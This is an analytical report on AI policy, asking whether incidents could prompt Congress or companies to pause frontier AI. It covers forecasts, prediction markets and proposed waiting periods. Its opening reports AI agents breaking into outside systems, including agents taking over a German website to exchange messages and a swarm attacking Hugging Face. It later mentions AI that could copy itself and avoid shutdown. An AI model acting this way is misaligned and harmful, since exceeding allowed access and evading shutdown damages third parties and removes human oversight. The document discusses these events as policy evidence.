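The second warning sign was that AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into outside systems several times. In May, OpenAI agents took over a German website and used it to exchange messages. The swarm that attacked Hugging Face had about a thousand agents, according to Kokotajlo (2026) in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*. When the German incident became public on 4 September, politicians were busy with other things, according to Irwin (2026) in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, and the Senate was in recess for another ten days.

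A week later Congress was in a panic, as Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. The main change that week was that Anthropic insiders had warned that AI could end humanity. The breaches alone had alarmed Congress much less, so lawmakers may have needed someone with inside knowledge to explain why the breaches mattered.

Members of Congress then moved relatively quickly. A letter asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel the House's recess (Solender (2026), *Mike Johnson urged to cancel House recess over AI warnings*). Senators Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their testing bill (Solender (2026), *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). A day later, two House Democrats announced a bipartisan appeal in Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). But AFP's *Alarm over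 AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) reported little agreement on what to do, and Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills.

The companies and the White House did more. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. In October the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) also reports that Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, now supports a kill switch for models that "go rogue".

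The third alarm came from a study of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks on the study and published its findings on 5 November. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) explains that the estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analysed the tests. Readers also cannot check much of the work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

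Within a week, the AI Futures Project forecast that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, also called for a pause.

California officials then proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories, and Representative Lori Trahan added self-improving AI to the catastrophic risks in her FRONTIER Act, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) counts three serious federal proposals, as of 4 December, to let a new regulator block dangerous models. It is unclear how much METR's report contributed, because Democrats had won both chambers of Congress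 two days before it came out. Anthropic postponed its next large training run at the end of the month, but Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

Between 11 and 17 November, faults interrupted Microsoft 365, payments at JPMorgan Chase, Apple's services and an internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA). Another fault grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours. The government and the companies said they had no evidence of a cyberattack or a link between the outages, and Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*). AI played an indirect part in the NSA outage. Clayton said some systems had failed to restart after staff patched flaws that AI had recently helped find in PHP, a programming language.

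The table separates what people said from what they did.

| Event | Speech about pace | Proposed law | Enacted law | Actual pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | Amodei asks for binding rules | Anthropic proposes a power to block models | None | No delay to training |
| Agent breaches, public by September | Company heads endorse a slower pace | Senators try to fast-track two safety bills | None | OpenAI pauses some training |
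| METR's report, November | Forecasters and researchers call for a pause | Three federal proposals to block dangerous models; plans in California | None | Anthropic postpones one run, perhaps for other reasons |
| Outages, November | Little change | None | None | No delay |

Three of the four events changed what influential people said about the pace of AI and led to proposals for new laws or a push to pass laws already proposed. None of the four led to an enacted law that slows frontier AI. One delayed training, and another may have.

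Neither delay seems to have reversed the general trend. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI twice as fast as a year earlier, despite Amodei's calls for a slowdown. In mid-November, two months after pledging to slow down, OpenAI published similar but less alarming evidence about its own research.

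### Five possible triggers

To lead to a law, a trigger would have to persuade enough members of Congress to vote for one. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats in the new Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Even if every Democrat supported a pause, which is unlikely, they would need four Republican senators to end debate. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. A trigger that changed Trump's mind would remove the need for an override, so it would have to persuade far fewer Republicans in Congress.

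The entries below are judgements, based partly on 2026 and partly on earlier disasters.

| Trigger | Would people blame AI? | How long would attention last? | Is a proposal ready? | Most likely response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-casualty attack aided by AI | Partly, after the attacker | Months or years | Yes, for testing and blocking models | Limits on who can use a model and for what |
| Loss of control with visible damage | Yes, if records show nobody ordered it | Months | Yes, including a kill switch and a pause | Shutdown of the model, possibly a wider pause |
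| Financial or infrastructure failure | Unclear for weeks | Days or weeks after service returns | Hardly any aimed at training | Repairs and reliability rules |
| Measured capability threshold | There is no harm to explain | Weeks, renewed by each new result | Yes, such as waiting periods | Audits and short delays |
| Public warning from insiders | There is no harm to explain | Days or weeks | Only if someone has already drafted one | Hearings and pledges |

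**A mass-casualty attack** would hold the public's attention longest, but a person would have committed it. After Las Vegas, OpenAI said that the information its model gave was already public. A company could say the same again unless investigators showed that the attacker had depended on the model. Even then, a pause in training would not take that model out of use. Legislators might find it more natural to restrict access to dangerous knowledge, or to ban companies from releasing the weights of capable models.

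**A loss-of-control incident** fits a pause better, because people would obviously worry that the next model might do something worse. The Hugging Face attack did little damage, yet OpenAI paused some training in the weeks after it became public. That is only one case, and the insiders' warnings came at the same time. Kokotajlo told senators that companies that automate their research will have swarms hundreds of times larger, which would mean several hundred thousand agents. If a swarm that size shut down hospitals, for example, the company responsible could hardly blame a customer. However, the kill switch that Guthrie supports would turn off only the model that had misbehaved.

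**An infrastructure failure** can do enormous damage without revealing much about AI. When outages struck in November, some people blamed AI before they knew the cause. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) linked the disruptions to panic buying. Officials then ruled out an attack, though Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, found that scarier than an attack. A failure that AI did cause might be just as confusing at first. After American share prices briefly collapsed in May 2010, regulators took nearly five months to publish a full explanation. Within five weeks they had agreed to halt trading in any large company's shares that moved too sharply, but they did not ban algorithmic trading. Most infrastructure failures would probably lead to a similarly narrow fix.

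**A measured threshold** could in principle prompt a pause before anyone is hurt, but it is hard to get people to agree that an AI system has crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have passed the threshold meant to give early warning. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

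The dispute over METR's 80% figure shows how technical these arguments can become. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more computing for experiments. In one of its formulas, progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If both double, progress doubles, but doubling labour alone would multiply it by only 1.46 (2^0.55), which is less than half of the increase. Tadepalli therefore attributes less than 50% of the acceleration to AI itself. If research compute matters this much, a cap on it would slow progress more than METR's figure suggests.

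Some survey evidence suggests that an evaluation result would change few minds. In a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, 22 people who disagreed about AI risk looked for events that would bring their views together. One group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 20%, and the other at about 0.1%. One of the best near-term candidates was an evaluator such as METR finding that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown. Participants expected that learning whether this had happened would narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. But they were forecasting their own beliefs about catastrophe, and a politician can support a pause without being sure that AI will cause one.

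**Warnings from insiders** don't depend on a disaster or an agreed measurement, and in September they alarmed Congress within days. They are also the easiest to dismiss as hype. In October OpenAI fired three employees, and one of them said it was for putting safety before the company's near-term interests. The firings might deter others from speaking, or make those who do speak more believable because they have more to lose.

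### Is it wise to wait for a warning shot?

A warning shot is an AI incident short of catastrophe that shows a larger danger. Some people who want a slowdown expect a warning shot to persuade people whom arguments have not. But in 2017 the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that no event would act as a fire alarm for advanced AI. He said a fire alarm is useful mainly because everybody hears it at once and nobody feels foolish for leaving. With AI, he expected people to keep disagreeing about the danger until the end.

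METR's report worked a little like a fire alarm among specialists. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) complained that people should have made many of these changes to their forecasts months earlier, based on what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said. But hearing it from outsiders who had been inside the company seems to have made a difference. Less than three months before, the chance of an acceleration as large as the one METR's figures implied was under 4% in even the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's models. The report therefore counts against the strongest version of Yudkowsky's claim, though Mowshowitz also notes that many sceptics remained.

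Timing is a more serious objection. Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. Mythos Preview appeared in April, and eight months later Congress was still considering bills that would let the government block such a model. If Christiano is right and Congress responds no faster to the next alarm, a law might well come too late. Hashim and colleagues think it is premature to give up on policy for this reason. A president can act sooner, as the June order to Anthropic showed. The Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, though an audit won't necessarily slow anything down.

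An alarm can also make governments want the technology more. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb, and the United States went on to build one first. A government frightened by an AI cyberattack might take control of the leading laboratories and tell them to hurry, especially if it suspected China was behind it. Trump's choice of an intelligence chief to lead his AI force suggests that he sees AI at least partly as a national security issue, which could lead to tighter control without slowing development.

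METR's finding may have had a similar double effect on investors. Faster research at a company is alarming if the research is dangerous, but it is also a reason to buy the company's shares. Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.3 trillion about two weeks after the report.

The more hopeful view is that smaller events can gradually build a coalition, so no single event has to be decisive. The FRONTIER Act gives this view some support. Trahan's revised version would let the government block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place. The June version, which she introduced with Jay Obernolte, would have done neither. Hawley, Guthrie and Representative Celeste Maloy, who helped draft one of the new bills, are all Republicans. However, the midterm results probably explain part of the change, and none of the three has endorsed a pause.

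Whether a coalition for a pause keeps growing depends on how many of its converts stay. Suppose that 44 Republican senators do not yet support a pause, and that each alarm persuades 5% of those still unpersuaded. If nobody changes back, six alarms are enough to win the 11 needed to override a veto. If half of the converts lose interest before the next alarm, support never rises much above four senators. These numbers are invented, but small incidents do seem to become less shocking with repetition. By late November journalists were already asking whether the outages were "the new normal".

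Supporters of a slowdown can make each warning sign more likely to lead to one by preparing in advance. The Center for American Progress's *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* proposes a committee of both chambers to deal with automated AI research. Having that committee in place might save weeks of argument over who should write a bill. Congress could go further and pass a law that automatically imposes a waiting period if an independent evaluator reports a specified result. Legislators might agree to this more readily than to an immediate pause, because those who doubt the danger would expect the result never to occur.

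## What probabilities do markets, forecasters and scenarios give?

Forecasts of a pause in frontier AI range from 2.5% to 40%, mostly because the questions differ, so averaging these two figures would not give a meaningful probability. The 2.5% forecast is for a leading company pausing all its largest training runs before 2026, and the 40% forecast is for Anthropic pausing training within three weeks in October 2026.

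The forecasts come from four websites. On Kalshi and Polymarket, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so someone who pays 10 cents presumably thinks the event is at least 10% likely. Manifold works similarly, but with play money. On Metaculus, users enter probabilities without staking anything, and the site combines them into a community forecast.

The oldest of these questions is Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024). Manifold users traded on a copy, *Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause on large training runs*. A looser question, Manifold's *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development*, also counts delayed products. Manifold's *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development* is much stricter.

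Kalshi's *AIPAUSE* gives the terms for its market on a company pause. ClearMarket's *Will any major AI company pause research for safety reasons before 2027?* (2026) and Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* recorded that market's price in June 2026. The Polymarket prices come from Orrery's *The market moved* and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026).

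| Platform | What counts as yes | Deadline | Probability and date | Forecasters or money | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic announces a pause of all training runs above a certain size, citing safety; any length counts | Before 1 January 2026 | 2.5% (range 1–5%), mid-November 2025 | 85 forecasters | No known announcement in time | Metaculus |
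| Manifold | Same | Same | 12%, May 2025 | 57 traders, play money | Same | Manifold |
| Manifold | A very large technology company announces a pause or meaningful limit on AI development, mainly for safety, and takes a concrete step | Before 1 January 2027 | 25%, May 2026 | 3 traders, play money | Deadline still ahead | Manifold |
| Kalshi | xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind pauses development or training of any model, or any other AI research, for safety reasons | Before 1 January 2027 | 10%, 3 June 2026; 13%, 8 June | $5,019 traded by 3 June | Deadline still ahead; an earlier yes would end it | ClearMarket, Solflare |
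| Polymarket | The US government removes public access to another Anthropic model | 31 December 2026 | 31%, early July 2026 | $10,400 traded | Deadline still ahead | Orrery |
| Polymarket | Anthropic pauses AI training | 31 October 2026 | 40%, 10 October 2026 | Not reported | No known pause in October | 24/7 Wall St. |
| Manifold | Major powers adopt a binding, enforced halt or strict limit on frontier AI | Before 1 January 2034 | 23%, March 2026 | 9 traders, play money | Deadline still ahead | Manifold |

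The two groups behind the first two rows may have agreed, even though one gave 2.5% and the other 12% on the same question. Manifold traders gave 12% in May 2025, with more than seven months left, while the 2.5% dates from mid-November, when about six weeks remained. A constant monthly chance that adds up to 12% over the longer period comes to about 2.5% over the shorter one.

Traders' expectations of a pause rose sharply in 2026. In June, Kalshi's traders gave a 10% chance to a pause by any of four companies over the next 212 days. In October, Polymarket's traders gave a 40% chance to a pause by one company over the next 21 days, which implies a daily chance about 50 times as high. Some of the increase may be due to differences in the contracts' wording, since 24/7 Wall St. gives the Polymarket price without the contract's rules. But Amodei's first essay and OpenAI's partial pause came between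 the two dates, and either would have been a good reason to raise the odds. Traders who bought at 40 cents seem to have been right that a slowdown was coming but a month early, since Anthropic announced its delay on 30 November.

### Did Anthropic's November delay count as a pause?

Kalshi's contract pays if one of the four companies, which include Anthropic, has "paused development or training on any model", or any other AI research, for safety reasons. Anthropic postponed its next large training run a month before the deadline, at least largely for safety reasons.

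The word "paused" fits awkwardly, because Anthropic delayed a run it had not yet begun. However, "development" is broader than "training", and work on a model begins long before its main training run, so the delay could still count as pausing development. The 14-day waiting period is a weaker candidate, because researchers lose one tool for two weeks while their research continues.

Journalists have used both "delay" and "pause". AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) links to a headline in which Anthropic "delays" training, above a summary in which the company "is pausing" it. The full contract accepts the companies' own releases and reporting by *The New York Times* as evidence, but the short rules on Solflare name only the *Times*, so the newspaper's choice of verb might influence how the market pays out. Kalshi can also open a review and decide the result itself.

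The contract seems more likely than not to resolve yes, since it covers any model and sets no minimum length for a pause. Traders could reasonably argue for no, because Amodei rejected "pausing" in the same essay that announced the delay. OpenAI's autumn suspension of training on its most capable models fits the contract better, provided that safety was the reason. A yes share bought for 10 cents in June may therefore pay a dollar, even though hardly any campaigner for a pause would say that one had happened.

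The answer changes under the other rules. Metaculus required a pause of all runs above a certain size, so Anthropic's postponement of a single run would probably not have been enough, even with a later deadline, unless the company had no other run above that size. Manifold's looser question would probably resolve yes, because Anthropic had just gone public at a valuation far above the required $100 billion and delaying one model is a concrete step.

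The November delay falls far short of an international moratorium. Manifold requires the United States, China, the European Union and Britain all to adopt one, or a smaller coalition that commits to forcing the rest to comply, with sanctions or export controls and credible threats to go further. It also requires real enforcement, such as inspections or compute monitoring. A US law that stopped every American training run for ten years would not count. Most of the measures proposed in Washington could therefore succeed without affecting the 23%.

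### What 23% over eight years means

The moratorium question had about 7.8 years left in March 2026. If the chance is the same every year, the probability that no moratorium happens in a given year is 0.77^(1/7.8), or about 0.967. The yearly chance of a moratorium is therefore about 3.3%.

However, the chance is unlikely to stay constant, because Trump rejects global regulation and will be president until January 2029. If the chance is 1% a year until then, it would have to be about 4.6% a year afterwards to reach the same 23% by 2034. The chance of a moratorium by the end of 2027 is 5.8% with the constant rate but only 1.8% with the rising one. This difference matters a lot to anyone who expects AI to automate its own research in 2027, because a moratorium in 2032 would come too late to prevent it.

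The yearly chance could also fall over time, because better algorithms may make a moratorium harder to enforce and people may fear AI less if it has done no great harm by 2030. Or the chance could be close to zero in most years and jump after a disaster. All these patterns are compatible with the same market price.

### Why the prices are weak evidence

Very little money was behind the Kalshi price. ClearMarket shows $5,019 traded in total by 3 June, including $4 in the previous 24 hours. By comparison, the exchange as a whole traded about $142 billion in the third quarter (Gouker, 2026, *What We Learned About Robinhood And Prediction Markets In Q3 Earnings*).

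This market is so small that a single order for a few dozen dollars may move the price, and the rise from 10% to 13% in five days may not reflect any news. Traders also have little incentive to correct a wrong price. Even a trader who spent a day studying the contract and found it badly underpriced might struggle to make a few hundred dollars, because so few people are trading.

Kalshi's rules also prohibit trading by employees of the companies and anyone else with confidential information about a pause, so the price reflects only what outsiders can guess. Metaculus' 85 forecasters had no money at stake, but their 2.5% is probably better evidence than a Manifold price set by three or nine people.

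Long horizons can also keep the price of an unlikely event too high for years. If the moratorium market used real money, a trader who was certain that no moratorium was coming could pay 77 cents for a contract that returned $1 in 2034. The gain is about 3.4% a year, and a safe bond might pay more, so few people would make that bet unless the exchange paid interest on the stake.

Market prices for a moratorium can also be too low because traders may be unable to collect their winnings after a catastrophe. Suppose the true chance of a moratorium is 20%, but in half of those cases it follows a disaster that has closed the exchange or made money worthless. Traders would ignore the cases in which they couldn't collect, so the price would be about 11% (10 ÷ 90).

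The price can also overstate the probability of a moratorium. If there were a 20% chance of a moratorium, always in time, and a separate 10% chance that there was no moratorium and AI killed everyone, the price would be about 22% (20 ÷ 90), because nobody could collect on a bet against the moratorium if AI had killed everyone. A price of 23% is therefore hard to interpret for the people who think the stakes are highest.

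### When would AI automate its own research without a slowdown?

The AI Futures Project's forecast that this will probably happen in 2027 assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, so it doesn't imply that the group thinks a slowdown is unlikely. Less than three months earlier, its most bullish member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

In the November forecast, Lifland and colleagues combined several methods. Most of them extend a recent trend until AI is good enough for a company to prefer it to a team of the best human researchers:

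| What they extend or model | Date it gives |
|---|---|
| AI's "research taste", roughly its judgement about which research to pursue | July or September 2027 |
| How much AI helps researchers, by their own account | Mid-2028 |
| How many of Anthropic's research tasks AI does | Late 2027 |
| How much faster research becomes with each gain on a general index of AI ability | July or December 2027 |
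| The group's full model, keeping only the runs that match METR's estimate of the current speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

The full model gives an earlier date partly because it includes feedback, in which AI speeds up AI research. The date moves later when the forecasters also require the model to match a smaller speed-up in May.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because several depend on evidence from one company and the forecasters name METR's report as the biggest single influence on them. If METR overestimated how much of Anthropic's acceleration comes from AI, as Tadepalli argues, that error makes several of these dates too early. The group also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

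### How good is the forecasters' record?

Most forecasters have underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' predictions with what happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public did worst. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Only company leaders were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. Todd found that someone who expected what a chief executive promised in six months to take six to 18 months would have done well.

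| Who forecast it | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | AI solves an open maths problem of the Millennium Prize kind in about 2054 (median) | September 2026 |
| Superforecasters | OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year between them by the end of 2026 | $100 billion a year by July 2026 |
| Most forecasters | AI can do software tasks that take a person three hours, with 80% reliability, by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
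| Todd | AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025; 94% by September 2026 |
| *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025 | The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year in September 2026 | About $65 billion a year |

Todd chose which forecasts to compare, and many of them concern benchmarks and revenue, where AI has done unusually well. Forecasters were more accurate about the wider economy. Most expected no large effect on output or employment by now, and there has been none.

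The implications of this record for a pause are not obvious. If AI becomes dangerous sooner than forecasters expect, frightening incidents should also come sooner, which would be a reason to raise the odds of a slowdown by any given date. But faster AI progress does not make Congress work faster. Forecasting a pause requires being good at predicting both politics and AI, and superforecasters have the best record on politics but one of the worst on AI.

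### How much time would the proposed measures buy?

The modelled delays are mostly short. Lifland estimates that postponing one training run by six weeks causes a delay of only two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the wait. The delay is short because the company's other research continues. When the run starts, it can presumably use what the researchers have learned in the meantime, and they may have used some of the idle chips for their experiments.

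A waiting period is more effective because it affects the use of AI to speed up AI research. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a developer give an auditor a short digital fingerprint of each saved version of a new model. For a fixed number of days afterwards, the developer may use that version only for safety testing. The wait would start at ten days and might grow to 90. An auditor could release one version early in an emergency, for instance if that version could stop a harmful model that was already loose.

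The proposal lets training continue during the wait. Stopping training too would gain more time, but annawang thinks developers would respond by submitting fewer versions for testing. Better algorithms would also accumulate unused, and progress might jump once training resumed.

An example with invented numbers shows how the delay builds up. Each new generation of models would take unaided humans 12 months of research. With the first generation's help, research goes twice as fast as it would with unaided humans, with the second's four times as fast, and with the third's eight times as fast. During a two-month wait, the company keeps working with the previous generation.

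| | Without a wait | With a two-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| First generation helps build the second | 6 months | 6 months |
| Second helps build the third | 3 months | 4 months |
| Third helps build the fourth | 1.5 months | 2.5 months |
| Total | 10.5 months | 12.5 months |

Each wait delays progress by one month instead of two, because research continues at half the speed it would otherwise have reached. Häggström assumed that research stopped completely during the 14-day wait, so 84 days is an upper limit on the total delay over six generations. But the delays add up, so later milestones slip further than earlier ones.

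Lifland finds the same pattern. The 60–90 day wait delays automated AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day wait delays that white-collar automation by about four weeks.

Another analysis, on the internet forum LessWrong, found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days, or a little over four months. Lifland's two-month figure is for a different milestone, so the two estimates conflict less than they first appear to. His estimate for white-collar work, which like superintelligence is a late milestone, is about the same as the LessWrong figure.

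The larger disagreement is about how much time people need. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because researchers are more than a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so in this view the United States cannot get enough time without an international agreement. Amodei's second essay hardly mentions such agreements, and Lifland takes that to mean Amodei thinks a domestic slowdown could be enough.

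They also prefer different methods. Amodei would block models that reach dangerous capabilities without matching improvements in safety. Lifland would cap the compute that companies may spend on AI research. He also supports waiting periods, but wants them to be longer than 90 days. His group once suggested that only models at least nine months old should assist with AI research.

### What do the scenarios assume?

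A scenario describes what might follow if certain people made certain choices, but it is not a forecast that they will. *AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published in April 2025, has one ending in which developers race and another in which they slow down. The two endings are not necessarily equally likely.

The slowdown ending depends on the people in charge of the leading American project accepting a delay just as AI is taking over AI research. A delay at that point would hurt their position in a race most, but they would also have the best evidence of danger, so the assumption is not absurd.

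According to Todd, the real world has moved 70% to 90% as fast as *AI 2027* by some measures. But Lifland and colleagues calculate that Anthropic is five months ahead of the scenario in how much AI speeds up AI research, based on METR's estimate. If they are right, the choice of whether to slow down may come sooner than it does in the scenario.

*AI 2040* is more openly a set of plans. Lifland cites its Plan A as one model for an international agreement. The United States would first pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to gain time and partly to convince China that it was serious. It would then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. Because automated research is forecast for 2027, the American pause would have to begin within months. Trump would have to reverse his position, or Congress would have to override him. Chinese leaders would also have to accept limits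 that they could verify and that did not simply preserve America's lead.

Plan B applies if those talks fail and China seems determined to race regardless. American companies would resume work, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead, while the government looked for ways to slow China. The plan doesn't require China's consent, but somebody in Washington would need the power to set the speed of private companies for years, and no existing statute clearly gives anyone that power. The American lead, which Finke estimates at about seven months, would limit the delay.

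Detailed plans like these can make an outcome feel more likely than it is. In a 1982 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union. Another group estimated the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break, and gave a higher figure, although a break after an invasion can't be more likely than a break for any reason. A reader who finds Plan A convincing may be making the same mistake, because an American pause followed by a deal with China can't be more likely than an American pause with or without a deal.

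The scenarios also don't match the market questions. If the United States and China carried out Plan A by themselves, Manifold's moratorium question would resolve no, because its rules also require the European Union and Britain to take part. Plan A could fail earlier than that, because it begins with an American pause before China has agreed to anything, and Speaker Johnson has ruled out such a pause.
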